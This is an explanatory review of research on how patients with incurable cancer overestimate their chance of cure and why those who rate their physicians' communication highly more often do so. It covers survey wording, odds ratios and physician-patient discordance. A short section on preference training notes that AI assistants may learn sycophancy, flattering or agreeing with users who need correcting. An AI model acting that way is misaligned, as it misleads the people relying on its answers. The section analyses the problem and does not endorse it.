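# Optimistic misunderstanding of prognosis in cancer care, and how patients rate candid physicians

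## What prognosis, cure and patient ratings mean in these studies

People with advanced cancer often have a prognostic misunderstanding, meaning that they state an expectation of cure or survival that is more hopeful than the medical evidence supports. In a national US survey, *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) found that most patients who had chosen chemotherapy for metastatic lung or colorectal cancer did not rule out that it would cure them, although it could not. The patients who rated their physicians' communication most highly were also the most likely to answer this way.

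The dispute is mainly over what this pattern means. Weeks and colleagues suggested that patients rate physicians as better communicators when they give a more optimistic account, in which case honest physicians would get lower ratings. A rival view is that honest talk about prognosis does not harm the relationship and that the link with ratings has another cause. Some patients who gave hopeful answers may also have known the truth but not wanted to repeat it to a stranger on the telephone. The survey cannot settle the matter because the researchers had no recordings of the consultations and did not ask physicians what they had told each patient.

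### What palliative chemotherapy can and cannot do

Metastatic, or stage IV, cancer has spread from the organ where it began to distant parts of the body. In most of the studies discussed here, "incurable cancer" means stage IV disease that doctors do not expect available treatment to eliminate, though treatment may slow it or relieve symptoms. Chemotherapy drugs travel through the bloodstream and kill dividing cells, which shrinks tumours for a time, but most metastatic cancers eventually become resistant and grow again.

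Treatment of this kind is palliative, meaning that it aims to lengthen life or make it more comfortable, and its benefits are real but small. For advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, *Eligibility of patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* cites a meta-analysis in which cisplatin-based chemotherapy added 1.5 months to median survival, the point by which half the patients have died. In one trial the paper describes, median survival was 6.7 months with chemotherapy and 4.8 months with supportive care alone. Quality of life over the first six weeks rose in the chemotherapy group and fell in the other. However, these trials enrolled relatively young and carefully selected patients, and side effects are common. Five-year survival on platinum-based drugs rarely exceeded 5–10%, according to *Long-Term Survival Heterogeneity Across PD-L1-Defined Subgroups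 in Pembrolizumab-Treated Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer*.

Colorectal cancer responds better to chemotherapy. *Survival benefit of chemotherapy in metastatic colorectal cancer* quotes a median survival of 11 months for trial patients with metastatic disease in the early 1990s. Chemotherapy has since raised the median to around 30 months, according to the introduction to a recent case report, *A Pathological Complete Response After Pembrolizumab*. Long-term cure is still rare. The small minority of patients cured in the earlier period had metastases that surgeons could remove, and they were cured by the surgery rather than by chemotherapy.

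The vocabulary itself causes problems. In a Dutch focus group reported in *Defining patients living long-term with incurable cancer* (Bouma, Stegmann and colleagues, 2025), a clinician said that patients hear "palliative" as a warning that they might die tomorrow, while "incurable" sounds less serious to them.

### Why expecting a cure differs from overestimating survival

Weeks and colleagues asked patients separately how likely chemotherapy was to help them live longer, to cure their cancer, and to help with problems the cancer was causing. A patient could therefore be right about living longer but wrong about cure. How long a particular person will live is uncertain, and a patient who hopes to outlive the median may well do so. But Weeks and colleagues considered it certain that chemotherapy would not cure either of the two cancers in the survey.

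Physicians' own forecasts show the same split between cure and length of survival. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, a review that predates immunotherapy, describes a study in which oncologists first estimated each patient's chance of cure and then, for those with no chance, the length of survival. They predicted cure quite accurately but got the length of survival roughly right for only a third of the incurable patients. Physicians' survival estimates are therefore an unreliable standard for judging patients' estimates, and asking about cure avoids much of that problem.

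Patients who don't expect a cure can still greatly overestimate their chances of survival. The same review reports on 917 people with advanced lung or colon cancer. Among those whose physicians gave them less than a 10% chance of living six months, 43% put their own chance at 90% or more. That gap is too wide to attribute to the ordinary difficulty of forecasting.

Believing that a cure is possible may also affect decisions differently from expecting to live longer. Weeks and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure but would refuse the same treatment for a substantial gain in life expectancy without a cure. If patients do choose this way, one who wrongly thinks that a cure is possible could accept a treatment she would otherwise refuse, even if she is right about how many months it will add. The evidence is limited, though,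 because one of the studies asked women with early-stage breast cancer about treatment for metastatic disease, a hypothetical choice for them.

### How newer treatments have blurred the word "incurable"

The patients in the 2012 survey received their diagnoses between 2003 and 2005. Since then immunotherapy has changed the outlook for some people with metastatic disease. The main drugs are checkpoint inhibitors, antibodies that block proteins such as PD-1, which restrain the immune system's T cells. Blocking these proteins can let T cells attack the tumour, and in some patients the effect persists long after treatment ends.

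Melanoma, a skin cancer, is the clearest case. Before 2011, median survival with advanced melanoma was under a year. Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues (2024), in *Final, 10-Year outcomes with nivolumab plus ipilimumab in advanced melanoma*, followed 945 patients randomly assigned to one or both of two checkpoint inhibitors. On the combination, median survival was about six years, and 43% of patients were alive at ten years, although half of them had taken the drugs for less than three months. Among those who were alive at three years and whose cancer had not grown, 96% had not died of melanoma by ten years. A few patients in the trial died of melanoma after the fifth year. Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes the drugs, funded the trial and helped design it, but registry data from ordinary practice also show long survival. Steenhuis, van Disseldorp and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Stratified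 Long-Term Outcomes of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors for Stage IV Melanoma*, found that 43.8% of Dutch patients who started immunotherapy for stage IV melanoma were alive after five years.

The change is smaller for the two cancers in the 2012 survey. In the same Dutch registry, 17.7% of stage IV lung cancer patients who received immunotherapy as their first treatment lived five years. Median survival was 16.8 months on the drug pembrolizumab alone and 12.6 months on pembrolizumab with chemotherapy, so most still died early. In colorectal cancer, immunotherapy works mainly against tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, which make up 4–5% of metastatic cases according to *Immunotherapy for Digestive System Cancers*. Five-year survival in that group was 54.8% for patients who started on pembrolizumab and 44.2% for those who started on chemotherapy, many of whom later switched to immunotherapy.

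US figures for all patients, whatever their treatment, show where things stand overall.

| Metastatic cancer | Five-year relative survival, mid-1990s | Diagnoses in 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 17% | 35% |
| Melanoma | 16% | 35% |
| Rectal | 8% | 18% |
| Lung | 2% | 10% |

*Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly report, gives relative survival rates, which compare patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population. These rates count everyone still alive, including people whose cancer is under control but not cured, so they are not cure rates.

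Specialists also disagree about what a cure is. Subramaniam, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Curability of metastatic cancer*, surveyed 126 cancer doctors, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and 82% thought that patients with metastatic cancer can be cured. Their median estimate of the chance of cure was 81% for testicular cancer, which has long been known as an exception, 32% for melanoma, 16% for colorectal cancer, 13% for lung cancer and 2% for cancer of the oesophagus. Nearly all of them (95%) would call a patient cured if the disease had not progressed five years after treatment stopped, but only 17% would if the patient had been stable for five years and was still on treatment. The respondents were volunteers with a median age of 39, and the researchers acknowledge that asking about testicular cancer may have influenced later answers, so the percentages reflect opinion only roughly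 and don't measure outcomes. Patients may mean something different by a cure. *Defining and modeling ‘cure’ in early-stage melanoma*, a literature review, notes that they often describe a "psychological cure", meaning freedom from the fear that the cancer will return.

Bouma and colleagues tried to settle the terms by polling Dutch patients, carers, clinicians and other interested parties in three rounds. The panel agreed on the label "patients living long-term with incurable cancer", generally for those who have lived with it for two years or more. Focus group participants still disagreed about cases with only a few metastases, because surgery or other local treatment sometimes cures them.

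A patient in 2004 who told an interviewer that chemotherapy was "a little likely" to cure her lung cancer was wrong, given the treatments available then, but a patient who says the same about immunotherapy for melanoma in 2026 might be right. The original finding stands. However, a researcher repeating the survey today would need to know each patient's tumour type and treatment to judge whether the answers were correct.

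### What a physician expects and what a physician says

*Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* distinguishes "foreseeing", the physician's silent estimate, from "foretelling", what the physician tells the patient. Later sections call these the formulated and the communicated prognosis. If a physician privately expects a patient to live four months but tells her "perhaps eight", and she dies after three, the physician made an honest error of one month and deliberately added four more. The patient may meanwhile have told an interviewer that she expected to live for years, which is longer than she was told. A survey that records only her answer cannot show how much of the error came from the physician's estimate, from what the physician told her, or from what happened between her hearing it and answering.

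Prognostic disclosure means telling a patient that the disease is incurable or how long they are likely to live. Candour is narrower. It means that when a patient wants to know the prognosis, the physician says what he or she believes without inflating it. A physician who discloses that a cancer is incurable but exaggerates the time left is not being very candid. A candid physician can still be mistaken, because candour depends on whether physicians say what they believe.

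With newer drugs, physicians can be more hopeful than what they tell patients, although the usual worry is the opposite. In the survey by Subramaniam and colleagues, 83% of doctors thought cure was a realistic possibility with immunotherapy, but only 44% would tell patients so. For chemotherapy, the figures were 40% and 27%. Many preferred words like "remission" because a late relapse would make "cure" look like a false promise.

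Prognostic discordance is a difference between a patient's estimate of the outlook and the oncologist's. It is "knowing" if the patient is aware of the difference. For example, a woman might give herself an even chance while knowing that her oncologist would say one in twenty. She has not misheard anything, so more information might not change her answer.

### How a communication rating works

The rating in the 2012 survey came from five questions, which the researchers derived from a standard family of US patient surveys. Interviewers asked how often the patient's doctors

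- listened carefully,
- explained things understandably,
- gave as much information about treatments as the patient wanted, including benefits and side effects,
- encouraged questions,
- showed courtesy and respect.

The researchers added up the answers and converted the sum to a scale from 0 to 100. As a rough illustration, if each of the five answers earned between 0 and 3 points, the maximum would be 15, and a patient who gave top marks on four questions and dropped one point on the fifth would score 14 out of 15, or 93. Weeks and colleagues sorted patients into bands of below 80, 80 to 99, and exactly 100, so the top band holds only patients who gave top marks on every question.

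None of the five questions is about whether the patient was told the truth. The closest one covers whether patients got as much information as they wanted, so someone who wanted to hear nothing about the limits of treatment, and heard nothing, can honestly give the top score. A patient with a falsely hopeful view of their prognosis also has no reason to give a lower score because of it. The questions are about how often "your doctors", in the plural, did these things, so a single frank conversation with one oncologist may barely affect the score.

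### Odds ratios and staged consultations

Studies in this field usually express the link between ratings and beliefs as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. In an invented example with two groups of 100 patients, 75 of those who rate their physicians highly expect a cure and 25 do not, which gives odds of 3. Among the rest, 60 expect a cure and 40 do not, which gives odds of 1.5. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 1.5, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Although the odds are twice as high in the first group, its patients are only 1.25 times as likely to expect a cure (75% against 60%). This difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities is larger when an outcome is common, as the expectation of cure is in these surveys. Researchers normally also report a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably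 well. If the range includes 1, the data are compatible with no association.

An odds ratio does not show what causes an association. Physicians might earn high ratings by talking hopefully, or hopeful people might rate every physician highly. Some researchers therefore use video-vignette studies, experiments in which participants watch scripted consultations that differ in one respect and rate the physician. If the scripts differ only in whether the physician gives a life expectancy, that is the obvious explanation for any difference in ratings. A limitation is that the participants are watching someone else receive bad news.

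### Preference training and sycophancy

A similar worry about ratings has come up in artificial intelligence. Developers of AI assistants commonly use preference training, in which people, or models used in their place, choose between alternative answers and the developers adjust the assistant towards the chosen ones. This may encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correcting. As in the clinic, the person who receives an answer may also grade it, often with no independent way to check whether it is true.

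## How many patients expect a cure, and whether their answers are beliefs

Weeks and colleagues drew their patients from CanCORS, a US study that enrolled about 10,000 people with newly diagnosed lung or colorectal cancer. Professional interviewers telephoned the patients four to seven months after diagnosis. If a patient was too ill, someone else answered for them. The analysis of expectations covers 1,193 people who had stage IV disease at diagnosis and had chosen chemotherapy. Of these, 710 had lung cancer and 483 had colorectal cancer.

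The survey has no information about the beliefs of patients who died in the first few months. It also leaves out people who turned chemotherapy down, who may have understood its limits better than the rest, but there were few of them. Of the surviving patients who had discussed chemotherapy with a physician, 94% opted for it.

### What the headline figures count

The interviewers asked patients how likely they thought it was, after talking with their doctors about chemotherapy, that the treatment would cure their cancer. Patients could answer "very likely", "somewhat likely", "a little likely", "not at all likely" or "don't know", and the interviewers also recorded refusals. Weeks and colleagues treated only "not at all likely" as accurate. By that standard, 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients answered inaccurately.

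These figures combine patients who were confident of a cure with those who thought it a little likely, did not know or would not answer, so they are not the share who expected a cure. A patient who says "a little likely" may only mean that she cannot rule out a miracle. "Don't know" is also ambiguous. In *Varieties of "Don't Know" in Expectations of Benefit*, Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2007) noted that some people entering early cancer trials who gave this answer were unable to make a prediction, while others were unwilling to.

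*Patient expectations of benefit from systemic treatments for metastatic prostate cancer*, which used the same response options, shows how much the share of patients with a misunderstanding depends on which answers are counted. Of about 100 men, 8% thought it very likely that treatment would cure them, 13% somewhat likely and 12% a little likely, while 8% did not know. Counting all four answers, as Weeks and colleagues did, gives 41%. The share falls to 33% without "don't know", to 21% without "a little likely" as well, and to 8% if only "very likely" counts. The lung and colorectal patients may have spread their answers differently, so these proportions can't be used to correct the 69% and 81%.

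Weeks and colleagues checked whether their cut-off for an inaccurate answer had affected the results. They first counted "don't know" and refusals as accurate. The same kinds of patients still tended to give inaccurate answers, but an apparent advantage for patients in integrated health networks, such as Kaiser Permanente, shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They then counted only "very likely" as inaccurate. Most of the associations held again, but college graduates now had about half the odds of an inaccurate answer (odds ratio 0.49) compared with people who had not finished high school. The main analysis had found no significant difference between these groups. Graduates therefore seem to have been less likely to be sure of a cure, but not clearly less likely to think one was possible.

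These checks concern which patients give hopeful answers. The percentages themselves still have to fall when an error is defined more narrowly.

As a third check, the researchers compared patients interviewed before the end of their first course of chemotherapy with patients interviewed after it, when experience of the treatment might have made them more realistic. Among lung cancer patients, 71% gave inaccurate answers before the end of the course and 65% after it. Among colorectal cancer patients, 84% did so before and 74% after. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, the difference was compatible with chance (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.10), which surprised them.

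### Differences by race and ethnicity

The largest differences in the survey were between racial and ethnic groups.

| Patients who did not answer "not at all likely" | Lung cancer | Colorectal cancer | Adjusted odds ratio, both cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 63% | 74% | 1 (reference) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 79% | 91% | 2.82 |
| Black | 82% | 91% | 2.93 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 88% | 88% | 4.32 |

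The gaps are wide even in percentages, which look less dramatic than the odds ratios, and differences in education and income did not explain them. Weeks and colleagues concluded that cultural factors affect patients' beliefs, how physicians and patients talk about prognosis, or both, but the survey cannot separate these. Some families may consider it rude or unlucky to say that a relative will not recover, in which case the gap would partly reflect what people are willing to say. If physicians explain less to patients from minority groups, the gap would reflect what those patients know.

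Patients with colorectal cancer also had higher odds of giving an inaccurate answer (odds ratio 1.75). Their cancer responds better to chemotherapy, and they were more hopeful about living longer and relieving symptoms. Their general confidence in the treatment may have influenced their answers about cure.

### How other surveys compare

Most earlier, smaller studies found that only a minority of patients believed palliative treatment would cure them. Weeks and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Those studies took place in specialist cancer centres, and most asked whether the goal of treatment was cure or palliation, so a patient could report the treatment's official purpose without estimating her own chances.

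An Australian survey shows how much the reported share of patients expecting a cure depends on how uncertain answers are counted. Beadle, Yates and colleagues (2004), in *Beliefs and practices of patients with advanced cancer*, gave a written questionnaire to 149 patients. Nearly all were on treatment, and all had an estimated survival of between three months and two years. Of those who answered the items on cure, 27% believed their cancer was curable, 42% were uncertain and 31% believed it was incurable. Counting only the first group gives about a quarter who expected a cure. Adding the uncertain patients, as Weeks and colleagues in effect did, gives 69%, the same as their figure for lung cancer.

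Two US surveys used questions similar to the original one. In *Expectations about the effectiveness of radiation therapy*, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied lung cancer patients from the same cohort and found that 64% did not understand that radiation was not at all likely to cure them. Among patients who answered about both treatments, 92% of those who were wrong about radiation were also wrong about chemotherapy. The wrong answers were therefore not random slips on the telephone, although patients determined to sound positive would be just as consistent.

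Agarwal, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers*, used the question in a New York cancer centre between 2017 and 2020. Nurses collected the answers in person, and doctors then reviewed each patient's records to decide whether treatment could cure that patient. Judging cases individually partly addresses the difficulty that newer drugs create. Only 25 of the 72 stage IV patients (35%) had accurate expectations. The older studies had found fewer errors at leading hospitals like this one, so the wording of the question probably explains more of the earlier difference than the type of hospital does.

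A more recent Spanish study by Lee, Jiménez-Fonseca and colleagues (2023), *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, used a scale from 0 to 100. It enrolled 986 people between 2020 and 2023, all unsuitable for curative treatment and about 80% with stage IV disease. They filled in the questionnaire at home before treatment began. Among the patients, 74% expected a cure, compared with 13% of the clinicians. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, 78% of patients with unresectable lung cancer put cure above 50 on the scale. In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, 73% of 90 patients put their odds of cure above 50%. Researchers interviewed these 90 patients straight after an appointment at which their disease had progressed or their condition had worsened, so a lack of recent bad news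 is unlikely to explain their hopeful answers.

| Survey | Patients | Form of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks and colleagues | Stage IV lung and colorectal cancer, US | Likelihood of cure in words | 69% and 81% did not choose "not at all likely" |
| Chen and colleagues | Incurable lung cancer, US | The same, about radiation | 64% did not understand that cure was not at all likely |
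| Agarwal and colleagues | Stage IV gastrointestinal cancer, US | The same, about cancer treatment | 65% inaccurate |
| Beadle and colleagues | Advanced cancers, Australia | Curable, uncertain or incurable | 27% curable, 42% uncertain |
| Lee and colleagues | Advanced cancers, Spain | Scale of 0 to 100 | 74% expected a cure |

People may not treat a 0-to-100 scale as a literal percentage chance, even though it looks more exact than words. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, oncologists gave cure an average rating of 44 out of 100, while patients gave it 81. Either these oncologists were very hopeful about unresectable lung cancer, or they did not mean the number as a percentage chance. If specialists use the scale loosely, patients probably do too.

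Patients still make errors when asked about the purpose of treatment. In *First impressions*, a study of 184 first consultations with an oncologist, 55 patients disagreed with the physician about the intent of treatment. Of these, 42 thought that a treatment the physician called palliative was meant to cure them, or were unclear about it. In *Agreement between patients’ and radiation oncologists’ cancer diagnosis and prognosis perceptions*, a Japanese study of 146 pairs, patients and oncologists agreed moderately well on whether the goal was cure or palliation, with a kappa of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, both studies included patients whom treatment might cure. A hopeful answer from these patients is correct, so agreement is easier to reach than in a group where everyone is incurable.

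Lee and colleagues cite earlier estimates of misunderstanding that range from 12% to 91%, so a single percentage means little without knowing the question, the response options and the patients. Still, the surveys support the conclusion that a large share of people with incurable cancer, and a majority in most of the recent studies, will not tell a researcher that cure is impossible.

### The case that hopeful answers express an attitude

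Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol, who had studied consent to cancer trials, objected soon after the 2012 survey appeared. In *Talking with Patients about Dying* (2013), a letter to the journal that had published the survey, they warned that patients may not be answering the question researchers think they are asking. In their experience, the most optimistic patients commonly explained their answers by citing the importance of a positive attitude rather than their assessment of their actual prognosis.

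For *Expectations of benefit in early-phase clinical trials* (2008), Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues interviewed 45 people in early trials of cancer treatments. They asked each participant how likely the treatment was to help, then how the participant had understood the question and arrived at the answer. The most common justification was a positive attitude, which 27 of the 45 cited. It was cited by 85% (11 people) of those who had put their chances above 70%, but by only 27% (3 people) of those who had put them below 50%. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if many high answers are declarations of optimism.

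Patients have a reason to make such declarations. According to Duke Health, where Weinfurt worked, many participants thought that expressing a positive attitude would make the treatment more likely to help them. People with cancer often hear that attitude matters. If a patient believes this, telling a stranger on the telephone that chemotherapy has no chance of curing her might seem like giving up.

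A larger experiment tested the effect of wording. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012), in *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, randomly assigned 171 patients to different questions. One group rated how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that the experimental therapy would control their cancer, and their average answer was 64.4%. Another group estimated how many people out of 100 in the trial could expect the therapy to control their cancer, and their average answer was 43.1. A third group answered the confidence question, discussed it with the interviewer and then answered the question about 100 people. Their average answer to the second question was 51.6.

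Because patients were assigned at random, the gap of about 21 points between the first two groups is due to the question, not to differences between the patients. Patients who gave higher answers to the confidence question tended to be more optimistic by temperament and to have more frequent spiritual thoughts and feelings. Higher answers to the question about 100 people were associated only with poorer knowledge of clinical research. Answers about one's own future therefore seem to reflect hope and personality as well as understanding.

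Weeks and colleagues asked patients about their own chances. Asking how many of 100 similar patients chemotherapy would cure might well have produced lower estimates, but it is less clear that many more answers would have been accurate, since only an answer of zero, or close to it, would match "not at all likely". In the 2012 experiment the average fell from 64 to 43, still far from zero. The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* points out that even 43 was higher than past trial results would justify. The experiment also asked about controlling cancer with an experimental drug, whose effects nobody yet knew, rather than about a cure from standard chemotherapy.

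Another weakness in the argument is that a patient can cite a positive attitude and still mean what she says. If she thinks optimism improves her odds, and she is optimistic, then a high estimate is correct by her own reasoning. Her answer would still be a belief, though based on her view of how attitude works rather than on anything her oncologist told her.

*Dispositional optimism and therapeutic expectations in early-phase oncology trials* distinguishes dispositional optimism, a generally hopeful outlook, from unrealistic optimism, a bias that usually means thinking one will do better than others in the same position. Each was independently associated with high expectations of personal benefit, but only unrealistic optimism was associated with the "therapeutic misconception", in which participants confuse the aims of research with those of ordinary treatment. The study partly supports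 Weinfurt and colleagues, because a high expectation does not prove that a patient has misunderstood the facts, although some of the high expectations did go with real confusion.

Weeks and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They accepted that patients may have sounded more hopeful than they felt, and that a skilled, sympathetic interviewer might have uncovered more awareness by probing further. They had tried to limit the problem by using trained interviewers with a fixed script and assuring patients that their doctors would not see the answers. They also noted that 20–30% of patients said chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them, so at least some people could admit this to a stranger. In their reply to the letter, they agreed that in-depth interviews would help, particularly alongside a study of what doctors had actually said.

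### Awareness that comes and goes

A patient may accept on some days that her cancer is incurable and hope for a cure on others. Both sides of this exchange tend to assume that she has one settled view, which her answer either reveals or hides. Weeks and colleagues interviewed each patient only once, so they could not detect such changes.

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, 73 patients at all stages of disease answered the question at least twice. Of the 35 whose expectations were accurate at first, 7 were inaccurate on the last questionnaire, and of the 38 who were inaccurate at first, 15 had become accurate. The overall share with accurate expectations rose only from 48% to 59%, although 22 of the 73 patients had changed category. Some of these changes may be noise in the answers, but a single survey would have classified a number of these patients differently if it had been given some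 months later.

If awareness fades, telling a patient once may not be enough. *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability* studied people with previously treated lung cancer. Those who recalled hearing both recently and in the past that their disease was incurable had about five times the odds of accurate awareness three months later as those who recalled only a recent conversation. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 19.78), partly because the comparison group had only 15 patients. It also depends on memory, and patients who accept a prognosis may be better at remembering being told.

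D'Mello, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Beliefs in Patients with Advanced Cancer Receiving Outpatient Palliative Care*, prefer the term "prognostic beliefs" to "awareness", because "awareness" implies that the truth about survival can be known. This is a fair objection when the question is how long patients will live, but a weaker one when the question is whether the patients in the 2012 survey could be cured.

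### Whether patients know that their oncologist disagrees

Researchers can test the objection by asking patients for their doctor's opinion as well as their own. A patient who wants to stay positive can then say that she expects to do well but that her oncologist does not expect her to. If hopeful answers mostly come from people who know the medical view, many patients should report such a disagreement.

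Gramling, Fiscella and colleagues (2016), in *Determinants of Patient-Oncologist Prognostic Discordance in Advanced Cancer*, did this with 236 patients and their 38 oncologists in Rochester, New York, and Sacramento, California. The patients either had stage IV cancer, or had stage III cancer and their oncologist would not have been surprised if they died within a year. All were in a trial of communication training. Discordance was equally common with and without the training, so the researchers combined the two groups.

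Patients and their oncologists separately estimated the patient's chance of living two years or more, choosing from seven options: 100%, about 90%, about 75%, 50/50, about 25%, about 10% and 0%. The researchers called a pair discordant if the two answers were more than one step apart. Patients also said what they thought their oncologist believed. If that guess was within one step of the oncologist's answer, the researchers counted the patient as knowing the oncologist's opinion.

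Suppose a patient chooses 90% and her oncologist chooses 25%. They are three steps apart and therefore discordant. If she thinks the oncologist would say 50/50, her guess is one step off and she is knowingly discordant. If she thinks the oncologist would say 75%, or says she doesn't know, she is unknowingly discordant.

| | Patients | Share of the discordant |
|---|---|---|
| Discordant with the oncologist | 161 of 236 (68%) | 100% |
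| Knew that the oncologist disagreed | 17 | 11% |
| Did not know that the oncologist disagreed | 144 | 89% |

In 155 of the 161 discordant pairs, the patient was more optimistic than the oncologist. Of the 144 patients who did not know that their oncologist disagreed, 42 said they did not know the oncologist's opinion, and the other 102 stated it incorrectly.

Only about one in ten of the discordant patients had a roughly correct idea of what their oncologist thought, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most hopeful patients know the prognosis and prefer not to repeat it. Most patients said they had discussed their prognosis mostly or completely with their doctor, but these patients were no less likely to be discordant than the rest. In about half of the discordant pairs, the oncologist recalled discussing the prognosis completely.

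However, patients and doctors may remember their conversations quite differently. In the Japanese study of radiotherapy patients, oncologists reported discussing life expectancy with more than two-thirds of the patients, but fewer than a third of the patients recalled such a discussion. Van der Velden, Han and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Prevalence and Predictors of Physician-Patient Discordance in Prognostic Perceptions in Advanced Cancer* that most physicians are unaware when a patient's view of the prognosis differs from their own.

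The racial difference appeared again, with 91% of the 22 nonwhite patients unknowingly discordant, compared with 62% of the white patients. If the differences that Weeks and colleagues found had come mainly from a reluctance to voice bad news, more of the nonwhite patients would probably have known their oncologist's view. The group is small and mixes several backgrounds, but the result suggests that poor communication is at least part of the explanation.

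Even so, the study does not rule out the objection. Gramling and colleagues acknowledge that patients' reports may not reflect their true beliefs. For example, a patient might give an optimistic rating out of superstition about predicting death. Such a patient might be just as unwilling to say that her doctor was pessimistic. Some of the 42 who said "I don't know" may have had a fair idea.

The study also asked about two-year survival rather than cure, and misunderstandings of the two only partly overlap. *Association of Prognostic Understanding With Health Care Use Among Older Adults* found that 53% of the patients who misunderstood whether their cancer was curable also misunderstood their life expectancy. More patients probably know that their doctor disagrees with them about cure than about two-year survival. "We cannot cure this" is short and easier to remember, and a patient may never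 have heard her oncologist put a number on her chance of living two years.

The Australian survey supports this. The standard practice in its clinics was to tell every patient that the cancer was incurable, and Beadle and colleagues asked patients what their oncologist had told them. Of the 100 who believed that their cancer was curable or were uncertain, 39 recalled the oncologist saying it was incurable, 28 recalled hearing it was curable, and 33 were unsure what the oncologist had said. *Coping and Perception of Prognosis in Patients With Indolent Non-Hodgkin’s Lymphoma* reports a similar gap among patients with a slow-growing blood cancer. Two-thirds said their oncologist had told them the disease was incurable, but only 35% thought a cure was unlikely. At least 31% of the patients therefore said they had been told the disease was incurable but did not think a cure was unlikely.

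Patients can know what their oncologist said without secretly agreeing with it. In the Australian survey, patients who recalled hearing that their cancer was incurable but did not accept it scored highest on wanting control over their treatment. Patients strongly committed to alternative therapies were also more likely to think their cancer was curable. People who act on a hope in this way probably believe it to some degree, so neither "misinformed" nor "just being positive" seems to describe them adequately.

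As a rough estimate, if we set aside all 39 Australian patients who knew that their oncologist disagreed, whatever their reasons, 61 of the 145 who answered (42%) neither said that their cancer was incurable nor recalled a doctor telling them so. In the study by Gramling and colleagues, the comparable figure is the 144 of 236 patients (61%) who were unaware that their oncologist had a substantially different view of their survival. The objection therefore lowers the estimate of how many patients are misinformed, probably by more for cure than for survival. But on these figures, roughly half of patients with advanced cancer still do not know what their own oncologist thinks about their chances of cure or survival.

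## The case that candour lowers a physician's ratings

The main evidence that candour lowers physicians' ratings is Weeks and colleagues' finding that patients who rated their physician's communication highly were more likely to give hopeful answers about cure. One might have expected the reverse, since patients whose physicians communicate well should understand their treatment better.

### How strongly ratings and hopeful answers go together

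Patients who gave their doctors a perfect communication score of 100 had 1.90 times the odds of an inaccurate answer compared with those who gave a score below 80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72). For patients who gave scores of 80 to 99, the odds ratio was 1.37 (0.93 to 2.02). That interval includes 1, so this result alone is compatible with no association, but the estimate falls between those for the other two groups, as it would if misunderstanding rose steadily with the rating.

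These figures come from a regression that adjusted for age, race, education, income and other characteristics. The raw percentages follow the same pattern in both cancers.

| Communication score | Inaccurate answer, lung cancer | Inaccurate answer, colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 80 to 99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

Among lung cancer patients, the odds of an inaccurate answer were 74 to 26 (2.85) for those who gave a perfect score and 61 to 39 (1.56) for those who gave a score below 80, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Among colorectal cancer patients, the odds were 85 to 15 (5.67) and 72 to 28 (2.57), a ratio of about 2.2. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.90 lies between these two, so differences in race, education and similar factors explain little of the association.

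The link also held when Weeks and colleagues counted only "very likely" as inaccurate, so it does not come from patients who hedged with "a little likely" or "don't know."

The gap between the top and bottom bands is 13 percentage points in each cancer. Most patients who gave low scores were also wrong about cure, so a low rating is a poor sign that a patient has understood the prognosis. Among patients who gave a perfect score, 26% of those with lung cancer and 15% of those with colorectal cancer said that chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them. Patients can evidently know the truth and still give their doctors full marks, so if candour does lower ratings, many physicians are unaffected.

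### Reading the odds ratio in the other direction

An odds ratio is the same whichever of the two variables one starts from. Suppose the top and bottom bands each contain 100 lung cancer patients, with the percentages from the survey.

| | Inaccurate about cure | Accurate about cure |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 74 | 26 |
| Score below 80 | 61 | 39 |

Reading across the rows, as above, gives 74/26 divided by 61/39, or 1.82. Reading down the columns gives the odds of a perfect score rather than a low one, which were 74 to 61 (1.21) among patients who were inaccurate and 26 to 39 (0.67) among those who were accurate. The ratio of these odds is also 1.82, because both calculations reduce to (74 × 39) / (26 × 61). The number of patients in each band doesn't affect the result, since doubling a whole row multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same amount. With an adjusted ratio,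 the match is close rather than exact.

Patients who rate their doctors highly are more likely to misunderstand, which also means that patients who understand are less likely to rate their doctors highly. After adjustment, patients who knew chemotherapy would not cure them had about half the odds (1 divided by 1.90) of giving a perfect score rather than one below 80. Weeks and colleagues therefore warned that honest oncologists may get lower ratings.

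The figure would be 1.90 whether candour lowered ratings or something else about the patients drove both answers.

### Other explanations for the survey result

For the association to show that candour lowers ratings, the patients who understood their prognosis must also have had franker physicians, and that frankness must have lowered the scores. Nobody recorded the consultations, so the survey provides no direct evidence of either.

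The regression did not adjust for temperament, so hopeful patients may have rated every physician highly. Some people also pick the most favourable option on any scale an interviewer reads out, which would produce both a perfect communication score and an answer of "very likely" to the question about cure.

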